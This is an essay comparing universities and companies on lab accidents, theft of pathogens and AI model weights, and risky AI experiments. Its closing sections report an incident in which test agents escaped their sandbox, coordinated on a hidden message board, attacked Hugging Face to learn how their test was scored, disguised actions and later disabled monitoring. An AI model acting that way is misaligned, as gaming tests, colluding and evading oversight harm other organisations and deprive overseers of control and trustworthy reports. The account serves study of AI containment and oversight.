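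Canadian academic institutions averaged 106.9 laboratory exposure incidents a year per 1,000 licences from 2016 to 2023, while private companies averaged 11.5 (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025, *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024*). Hospitals had about the same rate as academic institutions, and government public-health laboratories had a higher one. The gap between academic institutions and companies was wider in 2023, when academic institutions had 32 incidents on 216 licences and companies had four on 533 (Nafees, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025, *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2023*). The academic rate that year was nearly twenty times the company rate, although one or two more company incidents would have lowered that ratio considerably.

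These figures seem to confirm the claim, but a licence is a poor unit of comparison because a university with hundreds of people handling pathogens and a firm with five could each hold one. Counting affected people instead of incidents narrows the gap. *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada* (Tran, Abalos and colleagues, 2026) reports that incidents between 2016 and 2024 affected 193 people in the academic sector and 100 in private industry. Based on licence numbers for 2023, that is about five times as many people per licence in academia as in industry. If the average academic licence also covers five times as many workers as the average company licence, an academic worker is no more likely to be exposed than a company worker. Canada does not collect the number of workers, so nobody can check whether it does.

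Unequal reporting could also explain some of the gap. If universities reported 80% of their incidents and companies 25%, as in the invented example, the true ratio of incidents per licence would be about three to one instead of nine to one. Academic licences covering three times as many people would explain the rest. For reporting alone to explain the whole gap, companies would have to report only about one incident in nine even if universities reported them all, which seems extreme. However, some facilities do break the law by not reporting. During one on-site inspection, officials found unreported exposures from 2016 to 2023, but Nafees and colleagues do not say which sector was responsible.

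The sectors also do different work. In academic laboratories, 45% of the people exposed were students, and 30% were doing research on live animals, which can bite or move unexpectedly. Company and hospital laboratories tend to do more repetitive, standardised tests. If a company took over the universities' animal research, it might have many of the same accidents.

Company accidents were rarer but in some ways worse. In 2024 they affected an average of four people each, the most in any sector. The academic average was below one per accident, at 0.79, presumably because some reports lacked details of the people involved. Between 2016 and 2024, 35% of the people affected at companies were in incidents of moderate severity, the largest share in any sector, although the facilities rated the severity themselves. But 13 of the 193 people affected in academic laboratories developed a suspected or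 confirmed infection, compared with four of the 100 at companies. These numbers are too small to show that academic exposures are more likely to cause infection.

Few of the Canadian accidents were serious in any sector. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) reports that facilities rated 84% of the incidents from 2016 to 2022 as minor or negligible. In 2024, 93% of licences were for risk group 2, and only two licences covered group 4, the most dangerous. The data mostly cover everyday microbiology, not experiments that could start a pandemic.

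Canadian universities probably have more accidents per site than companies. Calling them "many times more dangerous" would be fair only if their accident rate per worker doing similar work were also many times higher, and the figures cannot show that. Canada could settle much of the question by asking every licence holder how many of its people handle pathogens.

### Coats, goggles and habits

Surveys of safety practice avoid some of these problems because they cover ordinary working days instead of accidents. A 2016 study by Schröder and colleagues found that researchers in government and industry wore laboratory coats and eye protection more often than academics did, according to the summary by Tran and colleagues. This fits the gap in risk assessment that Prpich and Unnerstall cited.

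The Canadian accident reports suggest the same. Problems with protective equipment were a factor for about 25% of the people affected in academic laboratories and 3% of those at companies. Those at companies also received more follow-up care on average, such as medical consultations, although a quarter sought none. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies may have a stronger safety culture but warn that the difference could instead reflect different hazards or easier access to a company doctor.

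This makes it more plausible that companies really do have fewer everyday accidents, and that the gap in the Canadian data is not only due to differences in reporting. But goggles mainly protect the wearer, and some of the largest known releases began with a failure in a building or a production process.

### Four cases

| Site | Who ran it | What happened | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas A&M University, 2006 | A public university | Four researchers caught Brucella or Q fever bacteria | No known spread to others |
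| Pirbright, England, 2007 | A public institute and the company Merial | Foot-and-mouth virus leaked from drains | Outbreaks in livestock at four farm sites |
| Rixensart, Belgium, 2014 | The drug company GSK | Live poliovirus went into the sewers | No known infections |
| Lanzhou, China, 2019 | A state-controlled vaccine company | Brucella bacteria escaped from a plant | 10,528 human infections |

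The Texas A&M case is mainly about concealment. The law required the university to report the infections to the CDC immediately, but it did not. Hammond uncovered them in 2007 through a public-records request. The CDC then suspended the university's work with select agents, and in 2008 the university agreed to pay a $1 million fine. This is strong evidence that neither legal duties nor a university's reputation guarantees honest reporting. But a private company does not have to answer public-records requests, so it might have concealed the infections for longer.

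At Pirbright, the public Institute for Animal Health studied foot-and-mouth disease, and the company Merial made vaccines against it, growing much more of the virus than the institute did. Their wastewater went through the same drains. The first treatment did not kill all the virus, and the pipes to the final treatment very likely leaked because nobody had maintained them properly, according to an independent review cited by Manheim and Lewis. The institute and Merial had disagreed about who was responsible for part of the pipework. The outbreak forced farmers to slaughter their herds and disrupted Britain's meat exports for months. Blacksell and colleagues count Pirbright as a research laboratory, which leaves out the company's part in the accident.

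GSK's plant in Rixensart, Belgium, released about 45 litres of concentrated poliovirus solution through human error. Most Belgians had been vaccinated against polio, so the virus had little chance to spread. A similar mistake in a poorly vaccinated region could have paralysed children.

The Lanzhou plant was making an animal vaccine and used expired disinfectant, so live bacteria escaped. Brucellosis can cause months of fever and joint pain, but it rarely spreads from person to person. The plant was state-controlled, so it is an awkward example of private industry, although it was a commercial manufacturer and not a research laboratory.

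### Frequent accidents and large ones

Blacksell and colleagues found 16 escapes. Only four were from vaccine plants, but those four accounted for more than 99% of the human infections listed. Almost all of these infections came from the Lanzhou accident. Without it, the review lists eight or ten infections from vaccine plants and 13 from the other laboratories, so which kind of site looks worse depends on whether Lanzhou is counted.

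There is still good reason to expect larger releases from factories, because a vaccine maker may grow huge quantities of a pathogen, while a research laboratory usually needs very little. When a pathogen spreads poorly between people, as Brucella does, the number of victims depends heavily on how much of it escapes. Moving small-scale research from a university to a company would not create this risk unless the company also started mass production.

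The quantity released matters much less when a pathogen spreads easily between people. In 2004 two researchers at a Chinese government institute in Beijing caught SARS. Blacksell and colleagues count 11 cases and 747 people exposed, and the mother of one of the researchers died. A university laboratory could therefore cause a much larger disaster than Lanzhou without ever having a large spill. The two Wisconsin accidents with altered H5N1 were minor, but people worried about them because of what the virus might do.

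The 1977 flu epidemic may have been the largest laboratory accident. It infected millions of people with a strain that had disappeared some twenty years earlier, and researchers are nearly certain that human activity brought it back. Manheim and Lewis note that the source could have been a laboratory accident or a live vaccine trial, and they do not rule out deliberate use. Nobody can attribute the epidemic to a university or a company.

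The accident data suggest that companies are probably safer than universities in everyday work, though by an unknown amount. The data can't show which sector is less likely to start a pandemic, because accidents that do so are extremely rare and companies seem to do little or none of the research that worries people most. A company with half as many needle pricks as a university would be safer for its staff, but it could still be more dangerous to the public if it worked with a more transmissible virus or took longer to report an infection to health officials.

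## Which sector better protects dangerous materials and models from theft?

A laboratory with few accidents can still be easy to rob, because the protective suits and filtered air that guard against accidents don't stop thieves. Preventing theft takes locks, secure computers and some knowledge of the people who work there.

Biology laboratories have to protect both their samples of dangerous pathogens and the skills of their trained staff, because a sample is of little use to someone who cannot keep it alive. In AI, the weights are the obvious target. Developers also have to protect their training methods, which could help a rival or a hostile government build a similar model, and their research computers, where an intruder could copy the weights or run the model. Someone who steals weights needs powerful computers but not the scientists who trained the model, so AI developers can rely less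 than virologists on a thief's lack of skill.

### Vetting people who handle select agents

Select-agent law requires an FBI check in every sector. The check is meant to keep these agents from "individuals who might intend to misuse them", according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments*. The FBI searches electronic records for facts that disqualify a person by law, such as a serious criminal conviction, so the check will rarely detect a plan to misuse an agent. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval, according to the Federal Select Agent Program. The FBI identified 18 people that year whom the law barred, seven of them because they were in the country unlawfully.

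Under the agriculture department's version of the security rule, eCFR's *§ 121.11 Security*, laboratories must also lock up select agents, escort cleaners and repair workers who lack approval, and check a lead scientist's stored agents when that scientist arrives or leaves. They must test their security plans with a drill at least once a year.

Stricter rules apply to Tier 1 agents, the ones the government considers most dangerous, such as anthrax and Ebola. In 2024, 52% of institutions in the Federal Select Agent Program were registered for them. These institutions need extra barriers, alarms and a quick response from guards or police. They must also assess each person's suitability before and after giving them access. The program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* includes a way for staff to report worrying behaviour by themselves or a colleague. In a small university laboratory,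 a student may hesitate to report a professor whose reference they need.

Known thefts are rare. In 2018, institutions reported no thefts and eight losses (material they could not account for), according to official figures quoted by Judicial Watch. The FBI found no sign of crime in any of the losses. But a laboratory can report only the thefts it notices. Microbes also multiply, so counting containers is a weaker check than it would be for nuclear material.

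Poor records can cause alarm even when nothing has been stolen. In January 2003, just before the current select-agent rules took effect, Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, reported 30 vials missing, and dozens of FBI agents came to investigate. Butler told them he had accidentally destroyed the vials, then withdrew the statement. A jury acquitted him of lying about the vials but convicted him of other offences, mostly over research contracts. Nobody has publicly established what happened to the vials.

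### The anthrax letters

If the FBI is right, the deadliest theft from an American laboratory happened on an Army base. In September and October 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to two senators and several news organisations. Five people died, 17 fell ill, and some 10,000 others who might have breathed spores took antibiotics, according to the US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010). Investigators traced the spores to a flask that Bruce Ivins kept at the Army's infectious-disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, and concluded that he had sent the letters alone. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no criminal court tested the evidence.

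The scientific evidence does not prove the FBI's case by itself. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reports that a committee agreed the spores shared genetic features with those in the flask, but said the FBI had not ruled out other sources. The committee took no view on whether Ivins was guilty. GAO's *Anthrax* (2014) found that the FBI's genetic tests were generally sound, although its four contractors developed them without a common framework. The FBI also relied on circumstantial evidence, such as the unusual hours Ivins spent in the laboratory just before each mailing.

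If Ivins did send the letters, vetting might have stopped him, but the guards around the base could not have, because he had permission to be there. In 2011 a panel of psychiatrists and other experts found that his psychiatric history should have disqualified him from the security clearance he needed to work with anthrax, as CBS News' *Panel* reported. He had left that history off his medical forms, and background investigators never interviewed a psychiatrist whose name he had given them. However, if investigators look harder at such histories, scientists who fear losing their access may avoid treatment.

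The laboratory was also lax about its own staff. ProPublica's *Secret Reports* describes two government reviews from 2002. They found that new staff could work with deadly germs before their background checks were finished, and that a personnel database still listed 80 people who had left. Starting in 2003, the Army tracked its stocks more closely and regularly screened staff for mental-health and behaviour problems. The anthrax case is therefore good evidence that a guarded perimeter does not stop an insider, but much weaker evidence about whether strict internal controls would have, because Fort Detrick had few of them in 2001.

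Although this was a government laboratory, its material had also reached outside researchers, including some at Battelle, a private non-profit contractor. Army auditors found that contractor laboratories did not screen the people who worked with anthrax and other pathogens. The FBI ruled out as suspects as many as 419 people who might have had access to the flask or to spores from it. When laboratories share samples, strict security at one is of limited use if security at another is lax.

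### Five levels of security for model weights

AI has no counterpart to the FBI check for select agents, so developers mostly decide for themselves whom to vet and how to guard their weights. In RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues proposed the usual scale for grading this security, based on the strongest attacker a developer could probably stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
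|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers who put limited effort into any one target |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable state hackers |
| 5 | Those states' top-priority operations |

Companies do not publicly state which security level they have reached, according to *Security*, a talk posted by the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker said that developers sometimes still kept model weights on researchers' own hardware, but expected that they would eventually keep them only in data centres.

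AI companies' public statements give partial evidence of how well they protect their models. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said the new measures were mainly meant to stop non-state attackers, and it did not promise to stop a determined government. Google DeepMind has named the security levels it recommends for models with particular dangerous abilities, but these don't show how close the company is to meeting them. Anthropic later delayed training a model while it improved security, which suggests that it did not think its existing protection was good enough for that model.

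The top security level is probably still out of reach. The first version of a detailed standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in 2026. It describes attackers with state-level infrastructure and expertise "years ahead of the public state of the art". For now, it is safest to assume that a leading cyber power could steal a company's weights if it made doing so a top priority.

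Companies have some reason to keep quiet about their defences, because a full account would help attackers, but silence also hides failures. In early 2023 a hacker took details of OpenAI's technology from an internal discussion forum, but did not reach the systems where the company built and kept its models. OpenAI told its staff that April, but the public learned of the theft only in July 2024, when the New York Times reported it.

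Discussions like those are one reason training methods are hard to protect. A company can keep its weights in a few guarded places, but its know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and its employees' memories. RAND has since extended its five levels to this kind of know-how.

### An engineer at Google

Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, stole know-how of this kind. Prosecutors said he copied more than 500 confidential files between May 2022 and May 2023, and raised the number to more than 1,000 in a later indictment, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The files described Google's AI chips, its networking equipment and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. The charges did not concern model weights. While at Google, Ding founded a company in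 China that proposed to train large AI models.

In January 2026 a jury took three hours to convict Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets (Bloomberg Government, *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, 2026). In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, but he upheld the theft verdict (The Standard, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*). Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September Ding was sentenced to a total of one day less than a year and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's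 company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities over the case (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026).

In the August ruling, the judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That may have helped Ding, but it reflects badly on Google's security. He was able to copy files for a year at one of the world's richest technology companies, so a better-organised spy could presumably have taken more.

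The case also shows a legal advantage that companies have. American trade-secret law protects information only if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Google had taken such steps, so it could help prosecutors convict a former employee of stealing its designs. If a university had presented the same designs at conferences, they would not have qualified as trade secrets.

### Copying a model through its answers

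A company's own customers can also copy its models' abilities. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026), a joint advisory published in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of copying American models since at least late 2024. The agencies alleged that these companies had sent the models millions of requests and trained their own models on the answers. Moonshot allegedly trained one model partly on answers from Anthropic's Claude. It weakened the hacking skills of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before releasing it.

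Distillation means training one model on another's answers. The copier sees only those answers and never obtains the weights, the numbers that produce them. The result is a different model that imitates some of the original's abilities. Someone who stole the weights would have the original model and all its abilities, including those its developer had decided not to offer to customers.

Distillation is also common and often harmless. The agencies call it "a legitimate and useful technique", but they object to the scale and to companies that got around regional restrictions and broke the American developers' terms of use. Reuters reported in November 2026 that Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique.

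Copying a model through its answers still matters for safety, because the copy may acquire a dangerous ability without the original developer's safeguards. Even level 5 security for the weights would not prevent this, because the copier uses the model as a customer. The developer can watch for suspicious use and close accounts, but the only sure protection is not to sell access to the model. A university that keeps a model for its own research has few outside users who could copy it this way. If it publishes the weights, anyone can download the model itself.

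### Why universities are easier to enter

A university would find it difficult to guard a secret model. Campuses are open, students and visiting researchers come and go every year, and many laboratories share the same computers. Security competes with teaching and research for money, and academics may resist restrictions on collaboration. A company can require its engineers to use only approved machines and can search its own network for leaks, whereas a university may let the professor who runs a project choose its software, admit its visitors and decide who gets the data.

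In May 2020, intruders broke into several shared European research supercomputers, including the University of Edinburgh's ARCHER, forcing them to shut down. Some apparently wanted only the computing power, to mine cryptocurrency, but the machines also held other people's research.

Sharing a model for research can also make guarding it pointless. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers at universities, governments and companies. About a week later someone posted them publicly online. Nobody has publicly identified the person, so the leak is not evidence against universities in particular. Meta was responsible for how widely it shared the weights, but it could not control every recipient's security.

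The US government has been pushing universities to improve their security since January 2021, when a presidential memorandum called for research-security programmes at institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science funding. Under guidelines issued in 2024, these programmes should cover cybersecurity, foreign travel, staff training and export controls. In 2022 Congress moved to keep members of certain foreign talent-recruitment programmes out of federally funded research. Ding had applied to a Chinese talent-recruitment programme, but a rule about federal grants would not have affected his job at Google. Canada now refuses some grants for sensitive research if anyone on the project has ties to particular foreign military or security institutions.

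Most of these measures concern disclosure, training and general computer security. They should make it harder for a researcher to hide a second job in another country, but they do not provide the protection that a frontier model needs. A university could comply with them and still leave a dangerous model within reach of dozens of people.

### Fewer targets, and the cost of suspicion

One argument for universities is that they have less to steal. This is largely true for AI. Companies train most frontier models, and much of what academic AI groups produce will be public within a year, so spies now have little reason to break in. But if governments moved frontier training to a university, thieves would follow, and the open campus would become a serious weakness.

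The answer does not hold for biology even now, because far more people have access to select agents at academic institutions than at companies. Both sectors must follow the same rules, and nobody publishes thefts by sector, so there is no good evidence that either protects its samples better.

Heavier security also harms people, mainly those who have done nothing wrong. From 2018 to 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that also prosecuted academics over undisclosed ties to China. Several of the academic cases failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee in 2021, and prosecutors dropped their charges against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2022. In a survey published in 2023, most of the scientists of Chinese descent who answered said they did not feel safe as academic researchers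 in the United States. If the country drives such scientists away, it loses their work, including any they would have done on safety.

Even a good screening test will flag many innocent people when thieves are rare. If one of the 8,902 people approved for access to select agents were planning a theft, a test that catches 90% of thieves and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else would flag about 178 innocent people and could still miss the thief. These error rates are invented, but real tests of character are unlikely to do much better. During the anthrax investigation, the FBI publicly pursued another scientist, Steven Hatfill, for years before clearing him.

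Suspicion based on nationality would not have fallen on Ivins, an American who had worked for the Army since 1980. Limiting how many people can access a pathogen or a model's weights is fairer, because no one has to guess who is disloyal. It is also easier for a company, which can give each employee access only to what the job requires. A university that did the same would have to keep some students and visiting scholars away from the research they came to do.

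## What have universities and companies done with dangerous AI experiments?

Most universities could not run the largest AI experiments, because they have neither the computers nor the models. The usual unit for comparing AI computers is the H100, a chip made by Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. In 2024 Princeton announced that it would buy 300, and the University of Texas at Austin 600. That put them among the best-equipped universities in the world, according to Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). An academic with access to such chips typically had between one and eight.

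About half of OpenAI's computing power served customers. The half used for research and development was still more than 1,400 times the Texas purchase, though Texas may have bought more since. University computing has been growing by about 18% a year and industry's by about 78%, according to the *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025). If both rates continued, the gap would double roughly every 20 months. The largest academic computing commitment in US history, also for Texas, is $457 million over ten years, according to BCG (2026). OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, or $457 million every three or four days.

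Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 87 notable AI models from industry in 2025, one from academia and five from collaborations between the two. The list is selective, so academics certainly made other models, but hardly any were near the frontier.

### What universities can still test

A university can find out what a model can do without training it, by paying a company for access or sometimes getting access free. In July 2026, OpenAI offered 100,000 academic researchers free access to its most advanced models through 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026).

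The model versions that matter most for dangerous capability evaluations have looser safeguards and are harder to get. In June the US government let Anthropic release Mythos 5, its strongest cybersecurity model at the time, to just over 100 American companies and institutions (Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*). Its successor, Mythos 5.1, went only to approved partners in September. Anthropic reportedly withheld it even from the British government's AI testing institute (ITPro, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). OpenAI also vets the people who get its strongest security models. Some universities may be among the approved partners, but academics elsewhere will usually be testing a model with its safeguards on. If the model fails to break into a test network, they may not be able to tell whether it lacked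 the skill or refused to use it.

Even so, academics do a good deal of this work. In 2024 a group at the University of Illinois found that agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 could exploit 13 of 15 publicly known software flaws when given a description of each. At OpenAI's request, the group did not publish its instructions to the model. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built CyberGym, a test with more than 1,500 known flaws. Universities also study models with public weights and test how well AI can persuade people. Many of these projects need little computing power. A good test can also be influential, because companies may run it on models that its designers cannot use.

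### Bots on a debating forum

A very persuasive AI could help someone spread propaganda or defraud people on a large scale. Reddit's r/ChangeMyView forum is an attractive place to measure this ability because people post an opinion there, invite others to argue against it, and publicly credit any reply that changes their mind.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on the forum without telling its users, its moderators or Reddit. The Decoder counts 1,783 comments over four months. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* revealed that the bots posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. For some comments, a second AI model first guessed the recipient's age, gender, ethnicity, location and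 politics from their earlier posts. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content before posting it, but evidently did not consider the false identities harmful.

Ho (2025) reported in the Washington Post that a university ethics committee had reviewed the plan the year before, as one of four studies in a project on using AI to reduce political polarisation. The committee warned that this study would be "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow the forum's rules, which banned undisclosed AI comments. The researchers went ahead without doing the last two.

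The university told 404 Media that the committee could not stop the researchers because its advice was "not legally binding" and the researchers were responsible for the study. Swiss law requires an ethics committee to approve health research on people, but not a study of online arguments. At American universities, an ethics board can refuse to approve federally funded research on people, and an institutional biosafety committee can stop a genetic engineering project from starting. The forum's moderators also said that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments partway through without consulting the committee again. If so, even a binding decision would have applied only to the original design.

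The moderators made the study public in April 2025, after the researchers told them about it. Reddit banned the accounts and said it would take legal action. The university gave the lead researcher a warning but stood by its approval of the study (Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025)). It also promised stricter reviews that would involve online communities before researchers experiment on them, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*. The researchers decided not to publish their results. In a draft summary that had already circulated, the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did.

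### OpenAI's version

OpenAI used material from the same forum to test its own models. It had the models write replies to existing posts and asked human evaluators to compare them with human replies. It did not post the AI replies on Reddit. In early 2025 OpenAI reported that evaluators found its recent models' replies more persuasive than a randomly chosen human reply about 80% to 90% of the time.

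| | University of Zurich | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | A live forum | A closed test using existing posts |
| Who judged the replies | The people whose opinions the AI was trying to change | Evaluators reading an argument about someone else's opinion |
| Consent | Nobody on the forum knew | The evaluators knew they were in a test, but the people who wrote the posts had no say |
| What the public got | A draft summary, but no published paper | Scores in safety reports, but not the full data |

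The Zurich study was more realistic because it recorded whether people said they had changed their minds. OpenAI's evaluators only judged whether a reply seemed persuasive, which is easier to fake with fluent writing. But to get that realism, the Zurich researchers deceived people who had come to the forum for an honest argument, sometimes about painful subjects.

Researchers could study the question with real people without deceiving them. In an experiment led by Francesco Salvi at the Swiss university EPFL, 900 people agreed to take part in short online debates against either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had some basic facts about its opponent, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64% of the cases where there was a difference. People who have signed up for a debate may argue less stubbornly than they would on a forum, so the experiment was less realistic than Zurich's, but it was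 more realistic than OpenAI's.

OpenAI handled persuasion better than Zurich in this comparison and published more, but it chose what to measure and report. In April 2025, the month the Zurich study became public, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework, so that policy no longer required the company to test for it.

Companies have also experimented on people without their knowledge. In 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to see whether emotions spread between them. Researchers at Cornell University helped design the study, but Cornell's ethics board decided no review was needed because Facebook had run the experiment. A company that owns a platform can do this kind of research without secretly using someone else's forum, and outsiders may never find out unless the company chooses to publish.

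### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It reduced their safeguards, as testers often do, and launched tens of thousands of AI agents, each a copy of a model working through a task on its own. The agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet and from each other. Many got around both restrictions, and hundreds broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

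According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and copied some private test material into a public dataset. They also took over an application belonging to a customer of another cloud company, and later gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data.

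OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had set up and used an unauthorised message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

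The agents were trying to cheat on their test, which unintentionally included some impossible tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. OpenAI's account puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions. The difference affects the remedy, because a developer can keep answers off the internet, but almost any test needs a scoring method, and a capable agent may try to tamper with it.

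The attack did not improve the agents' scores. The agents had reasoned that the scorer would check how they got each answer, but OpenAI's version of the scorer did not. Most of the agents already had an answer that it would have accepted.

Many of the agents also recognised that they were doing something wrong. One noted that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another hesitated, then took a fellow agent's message to go ahead as permission. A few refused to take part. The models had evidently learned something about ethical limits, but what they had learned was too unreliable to replace a working barrier.

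The investigation is the best outside evidence about the incident, but it has limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. They said these tools were often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had disguised what it was doing, though only on a small scale. OpenAI did not pay METR for the work, but it provided about $400,000 worth of free model use and could remove non-public information from the report. The researchers also acknowledged keeping in mind the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

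### The warnings OpenAI missed

In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team closed some of the gaps and restarted the tests, but its leaders did not know about the message board or realise what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several such warning signs.

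OpenAI already had software that reads models' written reasoning and flags dangerous plans, but had not turned it on for these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, though accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI says that its own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and that it connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and notified the company. California's attorney general says that, by OpenAI's own account, OpenAI learned of the problem from Hugging Face.

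OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said it should never have happened. It locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible, paused some training and moved staff to security and safety work. It now requires monitoring for tests in which its more capable models can use tools. After a severe alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. These changes cost OpenAI time and money, and its largest planned training run of this type was still on hold in late August. But the company launched GPT-6 Astra in early September. In October it reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

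### California's lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its precautions. Bonta wants the court to declare the company's conduct a public nuisance, order it to change its practices and make it give up any profits from them.

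According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta accuses the company of refusing to give details of all these incidents, so the public cannot tell how many were serious. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

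No court has ruled on these allegations yet. "Entirely foreseeable" may be too strong for the details of the attack, which relied on previously unknown flaws. It fits the general danger better, since OpenAI was testing the models because they might be good at breaking into computers, and its staff had already seen agents get out. OpenAI's defence that other companies have the same problem is probably true, but that is a reason to sue those companies too.

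The case could also show how much liability restrains AI companies. Unlike the US rules on dangerous pathogen research, liability does not depend on whether OpenAI takes public money.

### Was it a laboratory escape?

The incident resembles an escape from a biology laboratory in several ways. OpenAI was deliberately working with something dangerous to understand it, and relied on a barrier that it had checked but that had undiscovered flaws. Staff noticed smaller failures beforehand without grasping their importance. The weak point was an internal service that the separate agents could all reach, much as the foot-and-mouth virus at Pirbright leaked from drains shared by an institute and a vaccine company.

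However, a more capable AI model is better at finding flaws in the barrier around it, so a barrier that has held for years may fail against the next model. A laboratory's air filters, by contrast, work just as well on a flu virus that researchers have made more transmissible. The record of an AI barrier is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the record of a biological one.

An escaped virus also copies itself wherever it finds a host, and nobody can recall it. The agents attacked Hugging Face from computers that OpenAI was paying for, and OpenAI did not report any copy of a model leaving them. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it could stop the agents by ending the tests. Stopping them would have been much harder if they had copied a model's weights to somebody else's machines, which is one reason protecting weights matters for accidents as well as theft.

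Scientists still argue about the origin of the 1977 flu epidemic, whereas investigators had most of the agents' messages and reasoning within weeks.

Biology laboratories keep the strictest precautions for the most dangerous work. OpenAI did the reverse in July by running its most dangerous tests on models with fewer safeguards than the ones it sold to the public. The tests required removing some safeguards, but the monitoring software would not have spoiled the results, so leaving it off was a mistake.

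OpenAI later found that its usual product safeguards could make the models more than 100 times less likely to attack the systems around them. That might still not be enough for tests of this size. As a made-up example, if 1 in 50 agents would attack and OpenAI runs 20,000, it should expect 400 attackers, and a hundredfold reduction would still leave four. The agents also influenced each other. In July, one agent started the message board that hundreds of others then joined, so a few attackers could have been enough to draw in many others.

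### No known university counterpart

Nobody has publicly documented a university's AI agents escaping from a test and attacking another organisation. Companies have had many smaller incidents. Anthropic has reported agents that broke out of their test environments to cheat, and METR has recorded dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

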